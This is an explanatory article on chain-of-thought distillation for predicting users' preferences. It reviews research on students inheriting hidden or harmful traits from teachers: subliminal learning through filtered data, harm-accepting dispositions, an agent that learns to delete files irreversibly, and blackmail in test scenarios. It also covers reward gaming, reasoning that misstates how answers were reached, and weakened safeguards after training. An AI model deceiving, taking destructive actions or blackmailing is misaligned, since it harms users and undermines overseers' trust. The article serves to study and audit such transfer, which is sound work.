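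The rule-based traces that people liked most produced the least accurate students. All but one of the students were most accurate after training on the full DeepSeek-R1 traces.

The participants could judge whether a trace was clear and fitted the text, but not whether the model had used it. The same is true of anyone who reads a student's trace. For example, the student may write that the man reads at length only when money is at stake. This can be true of him and still have played no part in the prediction. One way to test this is to reverse the claim, let the student continue from there and see whether it picks the other reply. If it never does, its choice does not depend on that reason.

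Bhambri and colleagues recommend choosing training traces for accuracy and producing explanations for users separately. That would make the explanations easier to read, but they can also misstate how the model reached its answer. A service that shows users a reason for a prediction should test that reason first or present it only as a guess.

### Overconfidence and needless rechecking

Distillation can also leave a student worse than it was before. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied such failures in *Distillation Traps and Guards* by using reinforcement learning to make teachers that were deliberately hard to learn from. They rewarded the teachers for correct answers and for token probabilities unlike those of a small model. The teachers stayed accurate, but their students became much less accurate. On one set of mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher scored 65.1%,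 while its 1.7-billion-parameter student fell from 52.6% to 21.5%.

Zhan and colleagues looked at questions that the students answered correctly before distillation but incorrectly afterwards. On factual questions, the students often gave fluent, confident answers that were false. The suggested cause is that reinforcement learning had rewarded the teachers for guessing, and the students copied the resulting overconfidence. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it separately.

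On reasoning questions, some students reached the right answer, wrote something like "Wait, let me verify", and then switched to a wrong answer. When the teacher continued from the same point, it kept the right answer 89 to 95% of the time. The students seem to have copied the teacher's checking phrases without learning how to check an answer.

Whether rechecking helps depends on how often it repairs a wrong answer and how often it spoils a right one. If a is the probability that the first answer is right, g the probability that a recheck repairs a wrong answer and f the probability that it spoils a right one, then

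change in accuracy = (1 − a)g − af

If 80% of first answers are right (a = 0.8) and rechecking turns 5% of those wrong (f = 0.05), rechecking improves accuracy only if it corrects more than 20% of the wrong answers (g > 0.2). A student can recheck mathematics by repeating the calculation, but in the fig tree example it has nothing to check its guess against. If it changes right guesses to wrong and wrong guesses to right at the same rate (f = g), accuracy changes by f(1 − 2a), which is a loss when more than half of the first guesses are right. A project can measure f and g by comparing the first and last answers in each trace.

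These students had sabotaged teachers, so their failures don't show how common the problem is in ordinary distillation. But ordinary teachers can also steer a student towards wrong answers. Zhan and colleagues let students attempt each question several times and added up the teacher's token-by-token scores for each attempt, as in on-policy distillation. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher, wrong attempts got the better total on 22.8% of the easier mathematics problems. On a hard test of specialist knowledge, the figure was 65.6% with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and 59.7% with the 8-billion-parameter teacher. Length may explain part of this, because the totals were not adjusted for it.

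### The few words that decide the answer

A student can easily imitate much of a trace and still get the answer wrong. In an example from *Capture the Key in Reasoning to Enhance CoT Distillation Generalization* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025), there are two magenta and three silver phone chargers on a floor, and someone removes everything magenta. The student followed the teacher's wording closely but concluded that two chargers remained instead of three.

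To find the decisive parts, Dai and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write pairs of traces that took similar steps to different answers. If its original trace was wrong, they gave it the right answer and asked again. If the original was right, they showed it examples of spoiled traces and had it write one of its own. A program then found the smallest set of edits that would turn one trace into the other. These edits covered about 4.7% of the text on average. In the carpet problem, a correct trace and a spoiled one might differ only in that one has "165" and "149" where the other has "155" and "139".

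Dai and colleagues call the differences between the paired traces the key reasoning steps. The 4.7% figure measures how much text differs within pairs that were meant to be similar, though it is often quoted as the share of steps that the conclusion depends on. Some of the differences may only be rewording, and a step can be essential even if it is the same in both traces.

These few words have little influence on the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Dai and colleagues' remedy, EDIT, first fine-tunes the student on correct traces, including the ones GPT-3.5 had corrected. It then trains only on the words that differ within each pair, with the loss

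L = −Σ log p(key words in the right trace) + 0.025 × Σ log p(key words in the wrong trace)

Reducing this loss raises the probability of the right key words and, much more weakly, lowers that of the wrong ones. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 student averaged 46.5% over five tests with EDIT and 41.8% with standard distillation. Adding the corrected traces without the second stage gave 44.3%, so about half the gain came from having more training data. The older method of Hsieh and colleagues did better than EDIT on two of the five tests.

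The most practical finding is that the 1,402 pairs built from traces that GPT-3.5 actually got wrong worked about as well (46.4%) as all 5,207 pairs (46.5%). Rejected traces are therefore worth keeping. But the teacher and student both date from 2023 and wrote short traces, so the gain may not carry over to current reasoning models. If the method were applied to preferences, the corrected traces would also be post-hoc rationales.

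### Marks of the teacher in the student's writing

Students copy style quickly. Before training, Li and colleagues' Qwen student used almost no marker words such as "wait" or "alternatively". After training on QwQ traces, it used an average of 261 per response to AIME problems.

Such habits can reveal which teacher a student had. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, give outputs from several candidate teachers to the student and to an earlier version of the same model. The score for a candidate is

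average log-probability per token under the student − the same average under the earlier version

The candidate with the highest score is the likely teacher. This method picked the right teacher out of four after a student had trained on only 32 examples. It also identified DeepSeek-R1 among ten candidates for all seven of its publicly released students tested. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the method failed every time, so most of the evidence seems to be in the traces.

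OpenAI's o1 and o3 use special Unicode characters unusually often, which is a more specific mark. Students trained on o1's outputs gave its text a higher probability when it contained these characters than when plain-text codes replaced them. Three Gemma models that were probably not trained on o1 showed a weaker form of this preference, so it suggests that a student was trained on o1's outputs but doesn't prove it.

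A student can keep its teacher's sentence patterns through later training. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, identify a model's teacher from the models' text alone by replacing every word with its part of speech and counting runs of three to five, such as "determiner, adjective, noun". They tested 12 public models descended from students of DeepSeek-R1, ten of which had since gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without seeing more of DeepSeek-R1's text. The method identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all 12, on both mathematics and ordinary conversation, but not of the two original models from before distillation.

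A project that releases its student should therefore assume that others can identify the teacher, which matters if the licence did not allow the training. The method is unreliable at telling closely related teachers apart. Enough later fine-tuning can also erase the signs of the teacher, so a negative result does not prove that a model wasn't trained on a particular teacher's output.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, trace the origin of single sentences. They compute a typical token probability for each sentence the student writes:

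p = exp(average of log p_k)

Here p_k is the probability of the sentence's k-th token. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, p is about 0.71. They calculate p under the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. A sentence counts as the teacher's if the teacher's value is well above the original student's, and as the student's own if the teacher's value is well below it. If those two values are close but the distilled student's differs, distillation has usually strengthened something both models already did. If all three are close, the sentence counts as shared.

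In three distilled models, teacher sentences and strengthened sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on AIME and GPQA Diamond. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the model analyses the question and plans its approach. In LIMO-v2, a model trained on a small set of traces from several teachers, correct responses contained more teacher sentences early and more strengthened sentences later. In two smaller students of DeepSeek models, strengthened sentences were more common in wrong responses.

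These are correlations, but they suggest that a student's bad habits don't all come from the teacher. Distillation can also amplify habits the student already had, and removing errors from the teacher's traces would not fully prevent that.

### When style matters

A habit of style is cosmetic if removing it changes neither the student's accuracy nor the length of its output nor the way people judge it. Special characters and patterns of word types probably qualify. The marker words alone also seem to do little for accuracy, since removing them from the training traces cost at most 4 points, with no clear trend. (None of this rules out traits that pass to a student without visible signs.)

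Unlike other habits a student copies, length makes it more expensive to run. On the same set of questions, Rawat and colleagues got an average of 8,370 words from Qwen3-8B, 5,086 from DeepSeek-R1 and 1,800 from gpt-oss-120B. Li and colleagues found that training on QwQ's long traces raised the student's average response on AIME from 825 to 15,902 tokens and its accuracy from 16.7% to 40.0%, a gain that may well justify the extra length. On an easier mathematics test, length rose from 684 to 3,972 tokens, but accuracy rose only from 84.8% to 89.2%. For a preference task, where there is less to reason through, a project should compare students at the same token limit before accepting the longer style.

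Style can also mislead the people or models that grade traces. "Let me double-check" looks like care, but the student trained on shuffled steps used such phrases constantly while its reasoning became incoherent. Confident wording can mislead too. If the student writes that the man will "clearly" choose reply A, it may only be copying the teacher's habit. Grouping predictions by how certain they sound and measuring each group's accuracy will show whether the wording means anything. Graders should also score the answer separately from the trace, and rate some traces with the marker phrases removed to see whether those phrases raised the scores.

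## Biases and hidden traits the student takes from the teacher

A bias in the teacher's traces is harder to spot than a wrong step or a stock phrase, because each biased trace can look reasonable and the pattern appears only across thousands of them. The student also picks up some traits from text that has no visible connection to those traits.

### Why more traces don't remove a bias

Suppose 60% of users over 65 pick the shorter of two replies, but the teacher predicts the shorter one for 80% of them. A student learns this rate from n of the teacher's predictions. If b is the teacher's bias and σ² is the variance of a single prediction, then

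expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

Here b = 0.2 and σ² = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Increasing the number of predictions from 100 to 10,000 cuts the noise term of the error from 0.0016 to 0.000016 but leaves the bias term at 0.04.

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, prove a similar result for kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth curves to data. In their setting, the error of a student that copies a biased teacher stays above some fixed value, however much data the student gets. To fix this, they have the teacher predict the student's errors instead of the answers. The student makes predictions for examples with known answers, the teacher learns to predict how far off those predictions are, the student uses the teacher's estimates to correct itself, and the cycle repeats.

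If a teacher captures only half of any pattern it is trained on, a student that copies it also stops at half. With the remedy, the student learns half of what it is still missing in each round, so it reaches 50%, then 75%, then 87.5%. Yamamoto and Wainwright tested the remedy on artificial data and image classification, not on language models. A persona project could use its log of choices as the known answers, but it would have to retrain a large teacher in every round.

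Rejection sampling uses the same log and takes far fewer resources, but it can make this kind of bias worse. Suppose 60 out of 100 older users pick the shorter reply, and the teacher predicts the shorter reply for 80 of the 100, with no relation to what each user picks. It is right in 60% of those 80 cases, or 48, and in 40% of the other 20, or 8. The filter keeps these 56 correct traces, and 86% of them end in the shorter reply. The student therefore trains on a rate further from the true 60% than the teacher's 80%.

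### Safeguards that weaken during training

A student can also become more biased or less careful than it was before distillation. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they came from. The table gives averages for models fine-tuned on reasoning traces.

| Measure | Chat models | After training on traces |
|---|---|---|
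| Toxicity, neutral prompt | 17.72% | 41.93% |
| Toxicity, prompt that forbids toxic text | 13.46% | 40.89% |
| Stereotyped responses, neutral prompt | 4.91% | 4.46% |
| Stereotyped responses, prompt that encourages bias against a named group | 26.55% | 19.86% |
| Stereotyped responses, prompt that encourages bias without naming a group | 1.82% | 6.85% |
| Personal data disclosed, despite examples of refusing | 22.4% | 82.72% |

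Stereotyping changed little under a neutral prompt, fell when the prompt named a group and nearly quadrupled when it didn't. Kini and colleagues put models distilled from a stronger reasoning teacher in a separate category. Toxicity rose less in these models than in those in the table, but their safety score, the share of attempts to elicit harmful answers that fail, dropped from 80% to 20%.

The comparison is between each model and its own earlier version, not its teacher, so it can't show whether the student copied a bias or a safeguard weakened because the training data never exercised it. The disclosure result is the most worrying for a persona project. The test put names, email addresses and credit card numbers in the prompt and then asked for them, and a persona student also works with somebody's private history in its prompt.

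### Subliminal learning

All of these biases show in what the student writes about people. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) described a stranger kind of transfer, in which the training data contain no reference to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves wolves and thinks about them all the time.
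2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every response that contains anything except numbers and separators, until 10,000 valid examples remain.
4. A fresh copy of the same model trains on those examples, without the prompt about wolves.
5. The researchers ask this student for its favourite animal, using 50 different questions and sampling 100 answers to each.

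Before training, the model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on the numbers, it did so in up to 50.4% when both training and testing used Qwen's default system prompt.

Cloud and colleagues ruled out the possibility that training on any numbers changes a model's favourite animal. According to Graphcore Research's *Subliminal Learning*, they also trained a student on numbers from a teacher without a trait, and the other students' preferences still shifted towards those of their teachers. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning traces instead of numbers, and it could transmit harmful behaviour as well as a fondness for animals. Anthropic, which published the work on its research blog, warns that a teacher that games its rewards might pass on this tendency through reasoning traces that look harmless.

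Later experiments have tested a wider range of tasks. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a preference for an animal passed to the student in all eight new tasks, but unevenly. When the teacher wrote summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

Cloud and colleagues found that hidden traits transfer only if the teacher and student share a base model. If a Qwen teacher that prefers wolves writes the training numbers, a student from another model family normally doesn't pick up the preference.

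### A learned direction

How can numbers carry a love of animals? Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the answer in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token on the way to its output. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can change how a model behaves. Blank and colleagues measured two such vectors:

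v_teacher = average of [activations with the trait prompt − activations with a neutral prompt]

v_student = average of [student's activations − original model's activations]

The second is measured with a neutral prompt in both cases, so it contains only what training changed. To compare the vectors, Blank and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. As a small example, if v_teacher is (3, 4) and v_student is (1, 2), then

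cosine similarity = (3 × 1 + 4 × 2) / (√25 × √5) = 11/11.18 = 0.98

The student's vector is shorter than the teacher's but points in nearly the same direction. In the real models, the similarity rose steadily during training, but it stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers.

A high similarity could still be a side effect, so Blank and colleagues intervened on both the teacher and the student. When they removed v_teacher from a teacher that still had its trait prompt, the numbers it wrote transmitted almost none of the trait. Replacing the prompt with v_teacher produced numbers that did transmit it. Adding v_student to the untrained student made it express the preference much more often. Undoing a trained student's shift along that vector removed more than half of the preference, but not all of it.

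This suggests why a shared base model matters. The vector that gives the teacher its preference for cats also slightly changes which numbers it generates. A student that starts as the same network can predict those numbers better by making the same internal change, which also gives it the preference for cats. In a different network, the same shift in numbers would need a different vector, with different side effects. Consistent with this, vectors from an OLMo model made numbers written by a Qwen model harder to predict.

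The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Of 16 animals, Qwen's students generally learned to prefer those whose vectors most changed the untrained model's preferences (correlation 0.75). Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model, and its students learned none of those preferences.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found, in experiments with Gemma and Llama models, that students imitated the steering vector when researchers had added one to the teacher, but not when the teacher's trait came from a prompt. The explanation of how students pick up hidden traits is therefore less settled for prompted teachers, which persona projects use.

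### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, whose rank sets how many parameters it adds to the model. Transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. The table shows how often students named the wolf when a one-line prompt in training or testing identified the model as Qwen or ChatGPT.

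| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | None | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Most of the effect disappeared when the two prompts differed. Even the 19.9% in the third row may have little to do with the training, because students trained with no system prompt gave similar results when tested as ChatGPT. In the trained students, the shift depended largely on the word "Qwen" in the prompt. Switching on the added parameters only at that word recovered most of the effect.

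Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with low-rank training. But Cloud and colleagues reliably found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works.

The fragility of this transfer does little to protect a small project. Nief and colleagues found the strongest transfer in students trained with LoRA and run with the same system prompt they had in training. LoRA is a common choice when the budget is limited, and a finished student usually keeps its training prompt.

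### Traits that cross model families

Random numbers are also unusual training data. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, instead used ordinary questions and students with different base models. They used 22 short scenarios to train one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and another copy to avoid it. In one scenario, a change carries a 2% chance of injury, and the model learns either to hold the change or to treat 2% as low enough to go ahead.

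The teachers then answered science and general reasoning questions drawn from a pool of 16,364. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every teacher had answered correctly. The teachers included an unmodified model and a control that had learned harmless formatting habits from a separate set of 22 scenarios. The students therefore trained on correct answers to the same questions, and their training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

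The test, ManagerBench, puts the model in charge of an operation and offers it two options, one better for the operation and one safer for people. The table shows how often each model chose the safer option.

| Teacher's disposition | Teacher | Qwen2.5-7B student | Granite-4.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | 24.9% | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| Unmodified | 50.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| Harm-avoiding | 56.3% | 58.7% | 51.5% |

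The students of the two trained teachers differed by 27.7 points for Qwen and 23.5 for Granite, an IBM model. The order was the same for a third student model, Ministral-8B. The harm-avoiding Qwen student was slightly more cautious than its teacher, so the students did not just copy their teacher's rate. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became less willing to accept damage to property alone, so part of their change is a general preference for caution over completing the task.

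With teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, the effect was weaker, and the Granite students hardly differed from one another. The teacher's disposition also had no consistent effect on whether students complied with plainly harmful requests.

Some of the signal is in a small number of words. Tang and Yen marked each token where the other trained teacher would have chosen a different one after the same text. These made up about 2% of all tokens and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When the students trained without them, the gap fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of other tokens had little effect on either gap. The remaining 98% must also carry some of the disposition. The gap also remained when another model paraphrased every answer.

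A student can also pick up a teacher's traits without training on the teacher's text. Tang and Yen had students write their own answers to 6,943 questions while a teacher scored each token, as in on-policy distillation. The Qwen student avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. For the Granite student, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%. Both gaps are statistically significant, though smaller than when students trained on the teacher's text.

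### An agent that learns to delete

A preference for risk matters more when a model can act on it. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher on 150 tasks whose correct solution was to delete a file or account. The teacher then worked through 400 safe tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. They filtered out every record that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "purge", "wipe" or "clean", then trained the student, another copy of Llama-3.1-8B, on the remaining records.

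Dang and colleagues tested the students on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where the agent could delete something or choose a reversible step such as archiving it. The students chose deletion first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Chance plays a large part in this figure, since the rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. The student also chose deletion first more often than the original model when a Llama teacher trained a Qwen student, and when both teacher and student were larger Qwen models. At 32 billion parameters, the rate was 22.8% for the student and 6.6% for the original model.

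Part of the rise comes from distillation itself, not from the teacher's habit. Dang and colleagues trained a control teacher on the same 150 tasks, with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. Its students also became more destructive when they had to act immediately, but not when they could investigate first. Students of the deleting teacher remained destructive even when they could investigate. When their actions took effect in a simulated system, 33.9% of their attempts irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the original model. This is stronger evidence of inheritance than the single-step test.

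The filter itself may have left a clue in the data. It kept only 64, 245 and 127 of each run's 400 records, but nearly all of the controls' records. The deleting teacher often mentioned deletion even on safe tasks, and removing those records changes the mix of what remains in a way that checking one record at a time would not reveal.

The effect was smaller in a realistic test. On TerminalBench, where agents solve tasks in a real command line, Dang and colleagues measured how often an agent's first permission change gave every user full access to a file. This happened in 7.7% of cases for students of a teacher with this habit, and never for the original model.

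### A censored teacher and an uncensored student

In July 2026, CTGT, a company that sells distilled models, published a result that seems to suggest the opposite. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. DeepSeek V4 Flash is a Chinese model that avoids or softens many topics that are sensitive in China.

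One test of censorship uses 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and one about a similar matter elsewhere. One pair covers the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four models from American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100, and the score for the question about elsewhere was subtracted from the score for the question about China. The difference separates a model that avoids difficult topics about China from one that avoids difficult topics in general.

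On the 76 most political pairs, the gap was 45.45 points for the teacher, −1.39 for the student, and 0.43 for gpt-oss-120B before training. The student improved at finance without becoming measurably more censored.

CTGT has a commercial interest in distillation, although Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the models it sells don't use Chinese ones. Semafor also notes that the study covers only one pair of models and doesn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. The company has published its questions, scoring rules and code, so others can repeat the test.

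Arthur Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* found the opposite with another pair of models. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, actively denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on topics such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The student, the 3-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.2, denied about 1% of them before training and about 35% after training on the teacher's answers to 20,000 general prompts. A classifier flagged only four of those prompts as sensitive in China. Conmy notes that more general political content in the answers may have caused the increase, in which case the transfer would not be hidden as it was in the wolf experiment.

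### What could reconcile the results

A difference in model family can't be the whole explanation, because the teacher and student came from different families in both censorship studies, and Granite took on a disposition from a Qwen teacher.

The amount of data differs far more. In the discussion under cgorlla's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a reader quotes CTGT's write-up as mentioning 176 on-policy training examples and 181 completions for supervised fine-tuning. cgorlla, CTGT's founder, adds there that the on-policy loss covered only the 100 tokens after each corrected mistake. Conmy's student trained on 20,000 complete answers.

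The studies also differ in subject matter. DeepSeek's censorship is strong, but it may not affect how the model prices an option, in which case the finance answers would contain no trace of it. A teacher with a prompt about wolves has that prompt in context for every number it writes. Tang and Yen's teachers had a general attitude to risk, which might affect an answer about chemistry. So a trait's transfer probably depends on whether it is active while the teacher writes the training data, not on how strongly it shows in a test.

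The student's starting point may also affect what it takes from the teacher. Gpt-oss-120B already had settled ways of answering political questions, whereas Conmy's student was a base model with no chat training, which left more of its behaviour for the teacher to shape. But chat training doesn't reliably protect a student. Conmy also trained two students on answers from a Gemma model that blackmailed nearly every time in a test scenario. The blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26% in a chat-trained Nemotron model and stayed at 0 to 1% in a Qwen base model.

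Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* supports the idea that a student can pick up a trait from related behaviour in its teacher's answers. The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, with answers from different teachers. The student's doubt that the year was 2026 and its willingness to blackmail both depended on the teacher, even though the Gemini teacher and the student had different starting parameters. Its expressions of distress did not depend much on the teacher. The blackmail came largely from the 540 prompts on which a model had role-played, and the team suspects that the student learned to role-play readily, which led to the blackmail.

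CTGT's result is therefore good evidence that a small amount of narrow financial training doesn't make a model censored. It is much weaker evidence about a project that trains on tens of thousands of traces about people's tastes, opinions and habits. A run with the same two models and 20,000 general prompts would show how much the size and subject of the data matter.

### Prompts about people

Many of these experiments used a system prompt to give the teacher its trait, and personas are also supplied in a prompt. Telling a model that it loves wolves and telling it that a user is 68 and wants short answers may both shift its activations. But none of the experiments above used user personas, so what follows is inference.

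In the wolf experiment, the student never sees the prompt. In most persona projects, it does. If the student has the same base model as the teacher, the persona in its own input should already cause much the same shift, and training has little left to add. The risk is greater when the teacher sees more than the student, for instance when the teacher reasons from a full persona and the student gets only the recent history. The shift the student still has to learn is then roughly

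average of (shift from the teacher's prompt − shift from the student's prompt)

Suppose 80 of 100 users have personas that shift the teacher towards short replies by 1 unit, the other 20 have personas that shift it towards long replies by 1 unit, and the student sees no personas. The average shift is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 units towards short replies, so the student would lean that way for everybody, including the 20 users whose personas favour long replies. If the student's input included the personas, most of this lean would disappear.

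The effects of fixed instructions don't average out in this way. If every prompt tells the teacher to act as a consumer psychologist or to look for hidden preferences, and the student's input omits that instruction, every trace pushes the student in the same direction.

Training a separate LoRA update for each user comes closest to the wolf experiment, because all the traces used to train an update can come from a single persona. If the teacher is given the fact that the man with the fig tree is 68, it might pass on associations with older people that the traces don't mention. The student could then predict that he distrusts new technology, even though nothing in his history or the traces suggests it.

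How the traces are written might also matter. A teacher that argues in the first person, as if it were the user, is role-playing, and in Google DeepMind's experiments role-play also produced other behaviour. Traces that discuss the user in the third person may contain less of that other behaviour.

A student can show a hidden trait even if it only picks reply A or reply B. Students also choose one of two letters in ManagerBench, and their choices there differed by more than 20 points. If the man asks again about refinancing his mortgage, and one reply recommends a riskier loan, a student of a harm-accepting teacher might predict that he prefers that reply, and make the same prediction for every other user.

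## Checking a distilled student before use

Nobody has measured how often hidden traits pass to persona students, so each team has to check its own. Teams should plan these checks before training, because the comparisons need a copy of the untrained student and a second set of traces.

### The audit in order

1. **List the teacher's known faults.** Published tests, the developer's safety report and a sample of rejected traces are good places to look. For the fig tree project, the list might include assuming that older people dislike long texts, predicting too many likes and favouring risky loans. Each fault needs a test with a countable outcome. Run it on the teacher too, using the prompt from trace collection, since a trait that is inactive there may have left little in the data.
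2. **Test the student before and after training.** Use the same prompts and sampling settings both times. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tracked animal preferences while students trained on mathematical reasoning traces. Some preferences rose sharply and then fell back. A team that deploys an early saved version should therefore test that version as well as the last one.
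3. **Train a control student on a different teacher's traces for the same questions.** Keep the starting model, the number of examples and the settings the same, and use only questions that both teachers answered correctly. A before-and-after test is not enough, because Yanagisawa and colleagues also saw preferences shift after training on a neutral teacher's traces. The preferences that were strongest at the start fluctuated most.
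4. **Repeat the training with several seeds.** A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples.
5. **Test outside the training domain and without a persona.** A student that learned to choose between chatbot replies also needs questions about money, health and politics. The format matters too. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, students trained on reasoning traces seldom named the teacher's favourite animal in reply to a plain question, but did so more often when the question asked for reasoning in the training format. Each test should therefore run with and without a persona, in both formats.

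This audit looks for inherited faults. It doesn't replace the tests of whether the student predicts individuals better than the average does.

### Reading the result as a difference of differences

Suppose we suspect that the student stereotypes users by age. The test cases describe 68-year-old users whose past choices suggest they would prefer the longer reply, and we measure how often the student picks the shorter reply and gives age as the reason. The numbers in this table are invented.

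| Source of the traces | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected teacher | 3% | 10% | +7 points |
| Control teacher | 3% | 5% | +2 points |

effect of the suspected teacher = (10 − 3) − (5 − 3) = 5 points

Both students started as the same model, so their 3% starting rate cancels out and the effect is 10 − 5 = 5 percentage points. The starting rate is worth measuring because it shows that about 2 points of the 7-point rise would probably have occurred with the control teacher too. If the control student had also reached 10%, the fault could come from the training itself or from a habit that both teachers share, and switching to the control teacher would not help.

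### How many prompts and how many runs

To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 5% and 10%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

Distinguishing a 5% fault rate from a 7.5% one takes about 1,470 prompts per model. The prompts should be different cases, since repeated answers to one question carry less information than answers to different questions. If a fault never appears in 430 cases, its true rate could still be as high as 3/430, or about 0.7%. A team that tests twenty faults at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm, so it should repeat any positive test on new prompts.

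This calculation covers only the noise from choosing prompts, and training runs differ as well. Suppose three runs with the suspected teacher give 6%, 10% and 14%, and three with the control give 4%, 5% and 6%. The averages are still 10% and 5%, but the standard deviations between runs are 4 points and 1 point, so the standard error of the difference is

√(4²/3 + 1²/3) ≈ 2.4 points

With so few runs, a 5-point gap is not convincing. Six runs of each kind with the same spread would lower the standard error to 1.7 points and make the gap significant. Once each run has a few hundred prompts, more runs are a better use of extra money than more prompts.

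### Faults nobody has listed

An audit that checks only for listed faults can't find a trait that nobody suspected. Several methods published since September 2026 search for such traits in the training data or in the student's parameters.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes SALVE, a method that works on the data, so a project can use it before training the student. If a system prompt gave the teacher its trait, then in theory that prompt makes the teacher's answers more probable, on average, than any other prompt does. SALVE searches for that prompt in three steps.

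1. It puts 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go and tunes them until the model gives the dataset a high probability. The model's own parameters stay fixed.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into text.
3. It builds this text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

Hu and colleagues tried SALVE on lists of numbers from teachers with a favourite animal. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the animal. Used as a system prompt, it made the model name the animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the original prompt and 5% for the default one. SALVE also worked on datasets that had hardly changed the students trained on them, so a positive result is a reason to test the student, not proof that it has the trait.

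SALVE was less reliable when a steering vector gave the teacher its trait. In roughly a third of those runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but returned a different prompt. Recovered prompts can also contain invented details, such as a remark about carbs in one recovered from data that encourages flattery. A single prompt may describe only a dataset's strongest effect. Persona data could make this worse, because its strongest effect may be the instruction to predict preferences, which the team already knows about. Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to carry a trait.

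STIFLE, the October method in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, looks for what several students have in common. One teacher writes datasets for different tasks, and each dataset trains a separate copy of the same base model. The weight update is the change in a copy's parameters. A hidden trait should be about equally strong in every update, whereas a skill such as arithmetic should be strong in some and weak in others. STIFLE computes

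direction ∝ S⁻¹ × average update

where S is the covariance matrix of the updates. If trait and skill vary independently, this divides the average strength of each by its variance. Suppose a skill has strengths of 6, 3 and 3 in three updates, and a trait has strengths of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. The skill's average is four times the trait's, so a plain average would mostly show the skill. But the skill's average divided by its variance is 4/2 = 2, and the trait's is 1/0.0067, or about 150.

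The experiments covered ten tasks and nine animals. Each direction came from nine of the tasks and was tested on the tenth. Subtracting the right amount of it from the tenth student's update removed the preference for the animal with almost no loss on the task. Changing the update by several times that amount instead made the model bring up the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so a team can discover the trait without having guessed it.

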